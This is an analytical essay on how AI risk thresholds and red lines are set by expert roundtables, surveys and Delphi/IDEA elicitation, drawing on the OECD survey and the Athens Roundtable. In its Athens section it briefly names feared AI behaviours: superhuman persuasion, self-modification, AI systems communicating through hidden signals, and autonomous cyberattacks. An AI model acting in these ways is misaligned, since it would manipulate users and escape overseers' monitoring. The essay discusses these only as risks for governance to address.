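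According to the NHS's summary of the review, across 21 studies of several kinds of document, authors with conflicts of interest were 1.26 times as likely as independent authors to favour the drug or device (95% confidence interval 1.09 to 1.44). If independent authors favoured a drug in 50 cases out of 100, authors with conflicts would favour it in about 63. For guidelines alone, which most resemble a roundtable's report, *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline* gives the same estimate but a wider interval of 0.93 to 1.69, or about 47 to 85 cases in the same example. The evidence on guidelines is therefore compatible with a large bias and with none.

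The opinion may also come before the money, since a company may well hire doctors who already admire its drug. Nejstgaard and colleagues warn that differences of this sort could account for some of the association, and they are unsure whether non-financial interests affect recommendations at all.

The numbers don't apply directly to AI. A doctor with a consulting fee usually earns most of her income from treating patients, whereas an AI company's policy manager depends on the company for her whole salary and perhaps for shares. Her conflict is larger but more obvious, and the other participants can allow for it if they know where she works. The medical research is probably a better guide to an academic whose laboratory has a grant from a developer, or a charity with a developer among its donors. Their ties are more like the doctors' and are easier to overlook.

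### What groups do to their members' opinions

Participants can also distort a result when no money is involved. For *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007), Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie brought together 63 Colorado citizens to discuss global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. The groups from Boulder, a mostly liberal city, became more liberal on all three issues, while those from conservative Colorado Springs became more conservative. Talking to like-minded people had made both sides more extreme, an effect known as group polarisation.

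A roundtable with several sectors is less uniform than a group of Boulder liberals, but its members may still agree on the question under discussion. Before the Athens session, The Future Society had helped to launch the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign for international limits on AI. It openly built the session on that campaign and asked participants which risks should never be permitted. At least one participating organisation describes itself as a signatory of the call in its note *The Athens Roundtable* (2025). If most of the 76 had signed, they would probably leave with firmer support for red lines whatever the merits of the case. The number who had signed is unknown, and The Future Society's account includes no poll of their views before and after the session.

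However, Sunstein (2000) observed in the *Yale Law Journal* that the citizens' groups organised by the political scientist James Fishkin do not systematically polarise. He attributed this to their setting, in which participants receive written material with the competing claims on each issue. A convener of an AI roundtable could do the same by circulating the best arguments for both a lenient and a strict threshold.

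Groups may also discuss only what every member already knows, a second weakness that matters more for a meeting meant to pool knowledge. Suppose five people must choose between a lenient and a strict biological threshold. All of them have read that the model failed a public test of biological capability and that no attacker is known to have used it. Both facts favour the lenient threshold. But the developer has also seen a retrained version pass the test, the intelligence official knows that an extremist group is buying laboratory equipment, and the biologist knows that a supposedly difficult step has become easy. Together, these facts favour the strict threshold. If the five discuss only what they have all read, they will choose the lenient one.

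Psychologists call this situation a hidden profile, and groups handle it badly even when their members want the same outcome. In the experiment that *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making* describes, group members had the same preferences and were paid for choosing well, yet the groups still mostly chose the worse option. Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch, in *Information Sharing and Team Performance*, combined 72 studies of 4,795 groups and found that groups whose members shared more information performed better. Jarrett (2009), in *How to improve group decision making*, adds that groups in these studies did better on problems with a correct answer than when they were looking for a consensus opinion. Roundtables on thresholds usually have to answer factual questions and reach a consensus, which is a reason to settle the factual questions separately.

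Even if participants share everything they know, they may not reach the best decision. Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt, in *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, gave people partial information about job candidates and then had them read the record of a discussion that included every fact. They still hardly ever identified the best candidate. The study's title suggests that people judge new information by how well it fits the preference they already have. A convener should therefore collect each participant's private information in writing before anyone names a preferred limit.

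Another technique is to appoint a devil's advocate, who argues against whatever the group is inclined to choose. *Uncovering hidden profiles* reports that groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups in free discussion, but also had more personal conflict. It warns that the benefit may shrink when the hidden facts are harder to bring out, and that bad feeling may make it harder for a team to carry out its decision. Roundtable members do not have to carry anything out, so conflict is less of a problem for them, unless the convener needs them all to come back.

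### "Only the developers have the data"

A developer could reply that excluding companies would make a roundtable more independent but less informed. This is largely true when it comes to knowledge of capabilities. In the example above, only the developer knew about the retrained model, so a panel without the company could not have heard about it. Written evidence might not have been enough either, because the other members may not know what to ask until the discussion is under way.

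Holding the data is a reason to hear from developers, but it doesn't justify letting them choose the limit. Courts likewise question expert witnesses at length without putting them on the jury. A developer that left after giving evidence could still comment in writing on the draft, for instance to warn that no existing test can measure a proposed limit.

The argument also assumes that the developer will share unfavourable data. Participants in Athens expected firms to invoke trade secrets against demands for transparency, and several objected to the industry's insistence on quantifiable evidence before anyone acts. A company that demands such evidence and is the only one able to produce it can delay a threshold by producing none. Tests by an AI safety institute would reduce the company's control over the evidence, but they would reveal little about how customers use the model.

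### Which remedies would work?

Disclosure is the easiest remedy, but not a very strong one. In *Underreporting of conflicts of interest in clinical practice guidelines*, Bindslev, Schroll and colleagues (2013) looked up 254 people who wrote Danish guidelines in a public register of doctors' ties to industry. They found conflicts for 135 of them, who had worked on 43 of the 45 guidelines. They could check the guidelines' own disclosures only because Denmark keeps such a register, and AI appears to have nothing comparable for shares, grants and consulting fees. Disclosures can also be too vague. *Reporting of conflicts of interest and of sponsorship of guidelines in anaesthesiology* notes that panel members may name a company without saying which of its products is involved. An AI researcher who reports "funding from a developer" should also say whether the funding was for a test that the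 proposed threshold would require.

If the Chatham House Rule prevents a convener from revealing who attended, it could still publish totals, such as 20 company employees and 15 people with company grants among 76 participants. Those totals would be more useful than Berkeley's list of names without employers.

An independent chair could do more, because the chair decides who speaks and when the group has heard enough. The anaesthesiology study cites advice that a guideline panel's chair should have no conflicts of interest or, where this is impossible, share the job with a neutral expert on method. For AI thresholds, independence from industry isn't enough, because a chair whose organisation campaigns for red lines may steer the meeting towards them even without a financial stake. A judge, or a safety regulator from another industry, might be more acceptable to both sides.

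Keeping interested parties out of the drafting is probably the strongest safeguard, because whoever writes the text decides which objections count. The World Allergy Organization came close to this in its advice on cow's milk allergy. According to *Diagnosis and Rationale for Action against Cow's Milk Allergy (DRACMA) Guideline update*, an independent and anonymous committee judged the panel members' conflicts of interest, most members had none, and the organisation's staff did not help determine the recommendations.

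Conflict-of-interest rules need somebody to enforce them. *Financial Relationships between Organizations That Produce Clinical Practice Guidelines* examined 41 medical organisations that required most members of a guideline committee to be free of conflicts. Of these, 25 had issued a guideline for which most committee members disclosed ties to companies. AI conveners usually write their own reports, which keeps developers from writing them but leaves the convener's opinions unchecked. An outside reviewer could compare the draft with an anonymised record of the discussion.

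Paying civil society groups for their time would address a different problem, which is that some cannot afford to come. A company can send a salaried specialist who has prepared for weeks. A charity with three employees loses a third of its staff while one of them prepares and travels. The allergy panel's members received only travel costs, which may be fair to doctors with hospital salaries but not to such a charity. *Between Innovation and Oversight* finds that well-funded technology companies sometimes overshadow civil society in policymaking, and money for preparation could narrow that gap. The money should come from public funds or a foundation, at a rate agreed beforehand, because a charity that relied on a developer's fee would have the same conflict of interest that the other remedies are meant to remove. The charity would also need to see the developer's test results early enough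 to find someone who could explain them.

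## Do experts want several groups to set thresholds together?

In autumn 2024 the OECD and two research groups surveyed experts on this question. Respondents strongly opposed letting companies alone set thresholds, mildly opposed letting governments alone do so, and favoured panels drawn from several groups. But the survey left open whether such a panel should decide or only advise, and most of the people invited already belonged to a multi-stakeholder network.

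### Whom the OECD asked

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports on an expert survey and a public consultation, which together ran from July to October 2024. The researchers invited 379 people to the survey, 268 from the OECD's network of AI experts and 111 researchers from outside it, and 166 took part. Participants rated 98 statements on a scale from -2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree).

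Respondents were split fairly evenly among academia (25.9%), the public sector (24.1%), the private sector (21.6%) and civil society (20.7%), and the rest chose "other". They were less evenly spread across countries, with 31.0% living in the United States, 16.4% in Britain, 13.8% in France, 5.2% in Canada and about a third elsewhere. The conveners at Berkeley and Athens published less information than this about their participants.

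The published totals differ slightly. A flow chart shows 116 people who completed the survey and 55 who didn't, which adds up to 171 rather than 166. The difference is probably too small to matter much. Between 126 and 128 people answered the questions about who should set thresholds.

Selection is a bigger problem, because seven in ten invitees belonged to a network in which officials, companies, academics and civil society groups advise governments together. People who join such a network presumably think this is a good way to make policy, so their support for panels is weaker evidence than the same answer from a random sample of machine-learning engineers would be.

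The OECD's *Public consultation on risk thresholds for advanced AI systems* contained six open questions, such as what requirements to impose on a system that exceeds a threshold. Anyone willing to log in to the OECD's AI policy site could take part, but only 45 people did, even though the organisers extended the deadline by three weeks. Several were prominent specialists, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Sara Hooker, whose critique of compute thresholds other participants cited, so the consultation is better evidence of what interested experts think than of what the public thinks.

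### Panels, governments or companies?

| Who should set thresholds? | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society, affected people and others | +1.08 |
| Governments and companies, for example with governments setting the outer bounds | -0.03 |
| Governments alone | -0.42 |
| Companies alone for now, governments eventually | -1.03 |
| Companies alone | -1.43 |

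The idea of companies setting thresholds alone received the lowest of all 98 scores. Participants opposed governments setting them alone much less strongly, with a score less than halfway from neutral to "somewhat disagree". Schuett and colleagues write that participants "widely disagreed" with both ideas, which is fair for companies but too strong for governments.

The score for governments and companies together is harder to interpret, because a mean near zero could come from general indifference or from strong disagreement between two groups. If answers were split evenly between the two extremes, the standard deviation, which measures how widely they spread, would be 2. The largest standard deviation that Schuett and colleagues report for any statement is 0.97, so indifference or mild disagreement is more likely.

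The wording probably affected the results too. Three of the five statements contain the word "solely", and the two that scored highest do not. None of the statements about who should verify whether a model has exceeded a threshold said "solely", and respondents were fairly positive about state actors (+0.89) and even about companies assessing themselves (+0.79).

More importantly, the list did not include a regulator that decides after consulting a panel, which is close to what Koessler and colleagues, including Schuett, recommend. A respondent who agreed with them might well have rejected "solely by governments" and chosen the panel as the nearest alternative. So the +1.08 shows support for involving several groups, but not necessarily for taking the final decision away from regulators.

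Respondents also said who should provide input. Academic and research institutions scored highest (+1.43), followed by civil society (+1.28), intergovernmental organisations (+1.19), AI companies (+1.12), the people most affected by the risks (+1.04) and the general public (+0.66). Some participants worried that the public, including those most affected, often lacks the technical knowledge to contribute much. This concern is reasonable for judging a model's capabilities, but not for deciding how much danger to accept, which is a value judgement.

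Respondents supported company input even though they also agreed that conflicts of interest can influence the setting of thresholds (+1.54, the survey's second-highest score) and that companies may downplay risks to stay below a threshold (+1.44). The statement about company input assumed that somebody else would set the thresholds, so these answers are consistent if respondents wanted developers to give evidence without choosing the limit.

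Respondents agreed more about who should set a risk threshold than about how to arrive at one. They gave almost the same lukewarm support to justifying a threshold by expert opinion (+0.63), limits borrowed from other industries (+0.61) and cost-benefit analysis (+0.59). None of the survey's 98 statements proposed an actual limit.

### Where the private sector differed

Schuett and colleagues list five statements on which private-sector respondents gave clearly lower scores than everyone else.

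| Statement | Private sector | Other sectors |
|---|---|---|
| Compute thresholds should identify systems that need further scrutiny | -0.17 | +0.79 |
| Open models should have separate thresholds | -0.42 | +0.52 |
| A company whose model exceeds a capability threshold should notify an independent public body | +0.50 | +1.33 |
| The limitations of existing evaluations make capability thresholds hard to set and apply | +0.67 | +1.46 |
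| Capability thresholds should be based on risk thresholds | -0.08 | +0.70 |

Self-interest could explain the first three, since these rules would mean more scrutiny, restrictions or reporting for companies. It is less obvious why private-sector respondents worried less about the limitations of evaluations. They may know the tests better, or be reluctant to criticise the methods their employers' safety frameworks rely on.

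These percentages imply that only about 25 respondents worked in the private sector, and the largest gaps among 98 comparisons tend to overstate the real differences. Those 25 may not all have worked for AI developers. The respondents who agreed to be named included employees of Google and Microsoft, but also of the consultancy PwC. Four Microsoft employees share a single entry, which suggests that they answered together and perhaps gave something closer to a company position than to four personal opinions.

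The five questions in the table do not include who should set thresholds. If the gap on that question was smaller than those in the table, private-sector respondents must have averaged about -0.8 or lower on thresholds set by companies alone, which means they also rejected the idea, though less firmly than other respondents.

### Would a threshold set by a third party work?

In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked 76 experts about 27 ways to reduce the risks of general-purpose AI. One was an "intolerable risk threshold" set by a third party, such as a regulator or standards body. Companies would have to be ready to halt development and deployment immediately if a model crossed it. Between 51% and 78% of the experts agreed that this would be effective, depending on the kind of harm.

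These results do not mean that 51% to 78% of respondents wanted third parties to set thresholds. Uuk and colleagues asked respondents to assume that the law required each measure, companies implemented it properly and a capable regulator supervised them. They also warn against treating agreement as support for adoption. An expert could think that a mandatory halt would prevent attacks and still oppose it because of the harm to medicine. The survey also did not include a version in which companies set the threshold, so it cannot show that a regulator's threshold would work better than a company's.

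In their comments, several experts doubted that companies would halt while their competitors carried on. Several also thought thresholds suited weapons risks better than bias or harm to democracy. The wider Berkeley thresholds have a similar difficulty.

Uuk and colleagues approached 303 people, of whom about 52 worked in industry, and only six of those 52 replied. The researchers had refined their list of measures at a conference of the Center for Human-Compatible AI. The center's director, Stuart Russell, attended at least one of the Berkeley meetings and co-chaired the OECD group behind the consultation. The survey, the Berkeley meetings and the OECD consultation therefore drew partly on the same circle of people.

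*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a more recent survey, from late 2025, in which experts assigned the most responsibility for addressing AI risks to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. They judged users and the general public to be the most vulnerable. But "responsibility" covered both the ability and the duty to reduce a risk, so the ratings don't show who the experts thought should set thresholds.

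### What does the public want?

Members of the public also prefer governments to companies, but by less than one might expect. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025. Respondents saw pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI and chose one from each pair. The proposals varied in whether governments or technology firms would be in charge, whether safety or innovation came first, and whether the rules were national or international. These features varied independently, so the researchers could estimate how much each affected people's choices.

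Putting the government in charge made a difference of about three percentage points, so people chose such proposals roughly 51 or 52 times in 100. Putting safety before innovation made a difference of 12 points. The public seems to care much more about the purpose of the rules than about who writes them.

The small average also hides differences between countries. People in China, Germany, Britain and the United States preferred governments, Brazilians leaned slightly towards companies, and Indians and South Africans had no clear preference. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people look to private alternatives where the state seems less able to govern a complex technology. A roundtable of mostly Europeans and North Americans could easily miss these differences.

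In the same survey, respondents with high education, high income and professional or managerial jobs put less weight on safety than other people did, and more on government authority. Most members of an expert panel probably belong to this group, so a panel could agree on a looser limit than the public would choose, even if no company had influenced the panel. The survey did not offer a mixed panel as an option, so it doesn't show whether people would trust one.

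American polls give different impressions depending on the question. Gallup found that 54% of Americans thought the government should make rules for companies developing AI, and 53% thought companies should work together on a shared set of rules. Some people wanted both, since the figures add up to more than 100%. Only 16% would let each company write its own. Verasight polled 1,690 adults in June 2026. According to its *Americans want better AI safety guardrails*, 49% would generally give the government the final say when it disagrees with AI companies over safety, while 16% would give it to the companies. This question is closer to the case where a threshold matters most, when a company wants to release a model and the government objects.

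A poll in the Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* found that Americans narrowly preferred international scientific organisations to national government agencies for determining the course of advanced AI. The institute campaigns on the issue, and Uuk worked there, so its choice of questions deserves some scrutiny.

People may also want the government to decide without expecting it to decide well. CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* reports that this doubt is common across age groups and education levels. The Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that Democrats now have less confidence than Republicans in the government's ability to regulate AI, a reversal probably due partly to who is president. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*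 reports that people's trust in their own governments to regulate AI is highest in Southeast Asia and lower in Europe and North America.

### What a discussion adds to a survey

On 14 November 2024, two days after the Berkeley roundtable, an OECD expert group met under the Chatham House Rule and discussed the survey's early results. This lets readers compare the two methods on the same subject.

According to the OECD summary, participants in the meeting asked when a threshold is the right tool, a question that was missing from the survey. Their example was a speed limit, which makes sense because the danger rises substantially above a certain speed. Other dangers may have no such point. Schuett and colleagues later acknowledged that their questions may have implied that thresholds are desirable. In written comments, some participants had questioned the use of thresholds, but the survey included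 no statement about this, so the scores don't show how many others agreed.

A meeting also lets people clear up misunderstandings by asking what a word means. The statement that thresholds should be "future-proof" scored +1.47, among the highest in the survey. The researchers meant that thresholds should be updated regularly, but they concede that a reader could take the word to mean thresholds robust enough to survive technological change. Two people could therefore both have ticked "strongly agree" even if one wanted a limit revised every year and the other wanted one that never needs revising.

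However, a survey is much better at showing how many people hold a view and how strongly. The OECD's summary says that "some experts" wanted to separate the level of risk people will tolerate from the method of measuring it, which could mean three people or thirty. It also reports a consensus that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone, which leaves out the large difference between -1.43 and -0.42 in the survey. Survey respondents answer without first hearing a senior colleague's opinion, so they are less likely to be swayed by pressure to agree.

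One expert at the meeting proposed handling disagreement by collecting opinions and publishing the spread of answers instead of seeking a consensus. A convener could also repeat the survey after the discussion to see whether anyone had changed their mind. The OECD does not appear to have done this, and nobody knows whether the doubts about thresholds would have lowered the scores.

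## How is a roundtable run, from invitation to report?

Researchers have tested methods of collecting experts' estimates by checking the estimates against later events, but they know much less about how to run a discussion. *SUPPORT Tools for evidence-informed health Policymaking (STP) 14* (Lavis, Boyko and colleagues, 2009) advises health ministries on meetings much like roundtables, and reports that a systematic review found no rigorous evaluations of what such meetings achieve. Its advice rests largely on experience and on which features participants valued, but participants can value a meeting that leads to a poor decision.

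### Before the meeting

The convener has to decide what to ask and who will use the answer. Asking "Which AI risks are unacceptable?" will produce a list of dangers. "How much may a model raise a novice's chance of making a nerve agent before its developer must restrict access?" requires a numerical answer and shows that the convener should invite chemists. A regulator needs definitions that a court could apply, while a summit host may want a short list that ministers can sign. Lavis and colleagues warn that seeking everyone's agreement on the topic may give those who prefer the status quo a veto. A company that dislikes the nerve agent question, for example, could hold out for a discussion of voluntary good practice.

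Organisers next decide what participants should read. Lavis and colleagues recommend a brief that sets out the problem, several options and the obstacles to each, without saying which option to choose. *Assessing the usefulness of policy brief and policy dialogue* describes a 2018 meeting on immunisation in Nigeria, where the organisers sent the brief a week ahead and handed out copies again on the day. *An ethical analysis of policy dialogues* points out that writing a brief requires value judgements about which evidence to include. A one-sided brief can narrow the discussion before it starts. For example, if a brief on biological thresholds described three near-disasters and no medical benefits, few participants would arrive favouring a lenient limit.

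Lavis and colleagues suggest choosing participants by listing the roles that matter, then looking for people who can explain their group's views, learn from others and persuade their own group to act afterwards. These abilities don't always go together. A company's policy chief may be able to promise action, while the engineer who ran the tests can explain them. Fifteen to twenty participants may be enough, though some topics need twice as many. A meeting on malaria treatment in Burkina Faso had 38, and one in Cameroon had almost twice as many and split into four working groups. The invitation should name the planners and funders, so that invitees can judge whose meeting it is.

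### During the meeting

If part of the question is factual, participants should write down their own estimates before hearing anyone else's, because of the group pressures described earlier. This takes a few minutes and gives the convener a record of who changed their minds.

In a plenary, everyone hears every argument, but few people have time to make one. In an hour, 76 people could speak for 47 seconds each, while members of a group of five would have 12 minutes each. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) cites best practice that groups of more than five tend not to make full use of everyone's opinion. But small groups may reach different conclusions for reasons the other groups never hear, so the convener should bring them back together to compare their conclusions and reasons.

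Lavis and colleagues want a neutral facilitator who knows enough about the subject to correct misreadings of the evidence and can stop senior people from dominating the discussion. They advise against aiming for consensus, mainly because an official cannot commit her ministry after one afternoon of discussion. If participants agree anyway, the convener can report it.

The convener must also choose how to keep a record. A note-taker writes down what she thinks is important and may miss a quiet objection. A transcript records everything said, but some participants will speak less freely if they know they are being recorded, even under the Chatham House Rule.

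### After the meeting

Whoever drafts the report has to decide whether participants may comment on it. Comments can correct misunderstandings, but they also give a company's lawyers a chance to soften something its employee said. One solution is to accept corrections about what people said and publish new arguments separately.

Lavis and colleagues suggest publishing at least the brief and a short summary of the discussion. They also describe how the McMaster Health Forum, a Canadian convener, asks participants to rate each feature of a meeting from 1 to 7 and planned to ask them six months later what they had done as a result. Such follow-up is worthwhile because a meeting's effects may otherwise go unnoticed. In Burkina Faso, the effect was clear because the discussion contributed directly to the government's successful application for international malaria funding.

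### The Athens Roundtable in London

On 4 December 2025, about 140 people attended the Athens Roundtable, which The Future Society organised with the OECD and UNESCO. They spent the morning in plenary sessions on what frontier AI can do and how governments are responding. Two closed sessions followed in the afternoon, one on AI incidents and one, with 76 experts, on unacceptable risks.

The convener asked the 76 participants to identify risks that nobody should ever permit, and to explore how red lines could prevent them. Facilitated groups judged whether each red line was politically feasible and clearly defined, and whether violations could be measured. Then they discussed what to do in the short, medium and long term. The Future Society transcribed and anonymised the discussions and analysed them with the help of a platform called deliberAIde. Its account does not mention a background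 paper, private estimates or a round of comments on the draft, though any of these may have happened.

The account groups the results into seven domains. An annex has eight rows because it lists children's safety separately from manipulation. The table paraphrases one proposed prohibition from each domain. These proposals gained notable support, but not full consensus.

| Domain | A prohibition participants discussed | An objection or obstacle they raised |
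|---|---|---|
| Manipulation, psychological exploitation and children's safety | No deployment of systems with "superhuman persuasion" | Broad bans could restrict children's freedom of expression |
| Loss of control | No system may update its own weights (the numbers it learned in training) in real time | Self-improvement is continuous, so any threshold would be arbitrary |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | No answers that help malicious actors to develop such weapons | Rivalry between major powers makes new treaties unlikely |
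| Cyberattacks | No deployment of models that can communicate through hidden signals | The account gives none for this domain |
| Critical infrastructure | AI may recommend actions but not carry them out without a human | Adopting AI too slowly could harm a country's economy |
| Autonomous weapons and military escalation | No AI system may be able to launch nuclear weapons by itself | Inspectors cannot easily tell whether a human is merely rubber-stamping AI decisions |
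| Human rights and justice | No AI system may decide criminal sentences | Some states are undemocratic or enforce rights weakly |

Participants agreed more on how to make progress. The Future Society reports "strong consensus" for compulsory pre-release testing by evaluators independent of industry, and for tamper-proof records of what developers declare about their models. Participants broadly preferred gradual steps to waiting for a treaty. These steps could include conditions in government purchasing contracts and template laws that countries could adapt.

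They looked to a series of events in 2026 for the next steps, from India's AI summit in February to the G20 summit in December. They saw summits as promising places to define thresholds for specific red lines. Yet the ministers at Seoul had planned to identify thresholds together with groups like these, so there is some danger that summit and roundtable participants will keep leaving the job to each other.

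### Why did the session produce so few measurable limits?

None of the prohibitions contains a number, and some don't need one. An inspector can find out whether a model is directly connected to a power grid's controls, even if she cannot tell how carefully a human checks its suggestions. The lack of a number is a problem for prohibitions that depend on degree.

Superhuman persuasion is one of these. Participants wanted to keep a system off the market if it could shift beliefs or create emotional attachments "at a scale that threatens the autonomy of a large proportion of users". To apply this, an evaluator would need to know how large a shift counts, how long it must last, what proportion of users is large and what "superhuman" is measured against. A chatbot that changed the minds of 2% of its users might be less persuasive than a good salesman, but with 100 million users it would change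 two million minds.

Participants in the session suggested measuring persuasion with an uplift study that would also test AI working alone, but they didn't say what difference would be too great. A testable limit might prohibit release if a ten-minute conversation with the system moved opinions twice as far as one with a trained campaigner, and half the effect remained a month later. These figures are invented, but participants could have argued about them, and evaluators could use volunteers to test a system against them before release.

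One way to limit self-improvement is to ban updating weights in real time. Such a ban is fairly easy to check, but taken literally, it would prohibit a spam filter that learns from each message. It would also allow a company to have its current model design and train the next one, though participants feared rapid progress of that kind too. They objected that AI systems already help to train other AI systems, so any limit on this would be arbitrary. But governments set a minimum driving age even though it is arbitrary in the same way. The harder task is choosing what to measure, for example how much research a system completes without human help. The account proposes automatic restrictions when a system reaches certain capability milestones, with thresholds "yet to be defined".

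The session's design probably explains much of this. Asking what nobody should ever permit leads people to name categories, and The Future Society had already been campaigning for red lines before the session. The groups also had only several hours to cover seven domains, while Murray and colleagues needed a two-hour workshop to estimate the chance of success at one step of one type of cyberattack.

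Some participants distrusted the industry's demand for numbers. Their distrust is a good reason not to wait for proof of harm, but not a reason to avoid numerical limits. A limit agreed in advance would make it harder for a company to keep asking for more evidence.

### How Delphi and IDEA work

Two established procedures could have helped with the factual questions. One is the Delphi method, which keeps experts apart. Between rounds, a coordinator circulates their answers and reasons without names, so a junior researcher can disagree with a famous professor without either knowing who the other is.

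*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a three-round survey of 272 experts, 214 of whom completed every round. The experts answered in September 2025 and again in October and November, after seeing charts of the group's ratings and anonymous comments. To express uncertainty about a risk, each expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. For ratings of vulnerability and responsibility, the researchers declared consensus only if more than 60% of answers fell on the median and at least 90% fell within one point of it. For the severity of harm, they set no consensus test and reported the spread of opinion instead.

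The IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") is a modified Delphi that adds discussion. Suppose experts are asked how likely a criminal group is to succeed in making malware with a certain model. Each expert studies the evidence and privately gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess and her confidence that the truth lies within the range. She might write 20%, 50% and 30%, with 70% confidence. This format is meant to reduce overconfidence, which is common in experts' estimates.

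The experts then see each other's answers and discuss them with a facilitator. They look for differences in how they understood the question and for evidence that only some of them had. Afterwards, each expert gives a second private estimate, and the organiser combines these mathematically. *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* points out that the group therefore doesn't need to agree on an answer.

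### How accurate are the results?

One of the more detailed tests of IDEA concerned the Great Barrier Reef. In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) asked 76 people to predict 14 measurements, such as the density of a coral-eating starfish on one reef. They randomly assigned participants to eight groups and later compared the predictions with what monitoring teams found, except for a question on stranded turtles, which they could not check.

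In the first round, most groups' combined estimates were at least as accurate as those of the median individual. Discussion and revision improved the results further. During the discussion, one participant changed an estimate from 60 starfish per survey to 0.6, much closer to the true figure of 0.14.

Participants were still overconfident. The researchers had adjusted everyone's ranges so that they should contain the truth 80% of the time, but in the first round both individuals' and groups' ranges typically contained it only 69% of the time. Neither years of experience nor self-rated expertise predicted accuracy, and colleagues had not recommended the most accurate people for the study. A convener who invites only the best-known experts may therefore miss some of the best estimators.

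Hanea, McBride and colleagues (2017), in *Investigate Discuss Estimate Aggregate for structured expert judgement*, also report good results for IDEA on geopolitical events, and *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process* says the protocol has helped groups predict which research findings other scientists can reproduce. Much of this evidence comes from people who helped develop the protocol, so independent tests would be welcome. The reef study is only indirect evidence for Delphi. It supports private revision after feedback, which both methods use, but it didn't test whether keeping the experts apart would have worked better.

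Predictions about catastrophic AI harm are much harder to check than those of the reef experts, who had years of monitoring data and learned the answers within months. In the 2025 Delphi survey, experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if nobody took extra precautions. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. The researchers describe these figures as beliefs, not calibrated frequencies. A careful procedure can record such beliefs accurately, but they may still be wrong. The researchers add that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried about AI, and that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with good records do.

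### What happened when researchers used IDEA on AI risk?

At Murray and colleagues' workshop, experts estimated how much a language model would help criminals create malware. The organisers told them that the criminals' chance of success without a model was 25%. They then described five hacking exercises of increasing difficulty and asked what the chance would be if each were the hardest exercise the model could solve. For each exercise, the experts had seven and a half minutes to read and make a private estimate, five to discuss it and two and a half to revise it. One expert put the chance at 75% for the easiest exercise, then reduced it to 30% after the discussion.

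On average, the experts thought that the models of early 2025 would raise the chance to between 30% and 35%, and that a model able to solve the hardest exercises would raise it to between 40% and 65%. But the two discussion groups disagreed. One thought that such a model would greatly help criminals with limited skills. The other thought that the exercises were too tidy to reveal much about real malware, which requires solving many connected problems. Each group had settled on its argument during the discussion. This is a good reason to run at least two groups separately, since organisers who used only one might have mistaken its argument for the general opinion of experts.

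Only seven of the 20 people invited to the workshop finished, and the researchers also dropped answers from two experts who had misunderstood the question. Participants wanted to know how well the victim was defended and how long the criminals had. A roundtable that tried to set a threshold without specifying these details would have the same problem, and its participants might not notice without written estimates.

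Later projects required more work from experts. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) needed 50 estimates from each of nine experts for a single ransomware scenario, and every estimate had to include a range and reasons. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) spreads the two rounds over a longer period and lets experts answer in their own time. Most roundtable participants won't do this much work without pay. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) explores using language models in place of experts, and cites an earlier study in which models' ratings correlated moderately with human ones. Models would be cheaper, but a regulator might hesitate to use estimates from AI companies' products to set limits for those companies.

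### When is open discussion better?

The Delphi method suits estimates better than value judgements. In the 2025 survey, experts disagreed about who was exposed to each risk, which better evidence could in principle settle. They also disagreed about who should bear responsibility, which the researchers considered largely a matter of values. Another round of estimates would do little to help the experts compromise on responsibility.

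Open discussion is also better for inventing options. Lavis and colleagues note that participants who dislike every option may combine parts of several. If a company rejects a ban on releasing a model and a civil society group rejects unrestricted release, somebody in the discussion might suggest giving hospitals and vetted laboratories access first. The group could not have chosen this in a questionnaire that offered only unrestricted release or a ban.

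A roundtable on thresholds can use both methods. Participants could start by openly discussing what the question means, then estimate the danger privately, compare their reasons and estimate again. They could then openly discuss how much of that danger people should accept, since by then they would know which disagreements were about facts.

### How can a reader spot a badly run meeting?

A reader can first check whether the proposals match the risks. In the Athens account, they do not match for cyberattacks. The first unacceptable risk in that domain is AI that plans attacks or finds and exploits security flaws by itself, but the two red lines that follow cover only hidden communication and access to sensitive data and infrastructure. Participants may have hesitated to ban a skill that also helps defenders find and repair flaws. If so, the account should have included this reason, because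 without it a reader cannot tell whether the omission was deliberate.

Repetition is another warning sign, because it may mean that the drafters failed to merge notes from different groups. The Athens account proposes restrictions on hidden communication between AI systems in three domains, though the danger may well matter in all three. The account also refers to "some", "several" and "many" participants without giving numbers, although the organisers could have counted speakers from their transcripts. When a report gives numerical estimates, it should include the ranges and the reasons, since an average can hide a split between two groups.

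Missing objections are more serious. The Athens account does fairly well, because it includes several objections that are awkward for a campaign for red lines, such as that any limit on self-improvement would be arbitrary. If a report on a disputed threshold mentions no disagreement, the critics probably stayed away or kept quiet, or the drafter left out their objections.

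## How do participants' judgements become a threshold?

Roundtable participants may agree that a danger is serious, and even estimate its likelihood, but an evaluator still needs a threshold to test a model against. Koessler and colleagues describe how to set one, partly by analogy with US nuclear regulators, who use risk limits to help decide which precautions to require of power plants. First, somebody decides how much risk is acceptable. Experts then map how an AI system's capabilities could lead to harm, and use the map to find the capability at which the risk would exceed the acceptable level. That capability becomes the threshold. The map also helps identify safeguards that would bring the risk back down.

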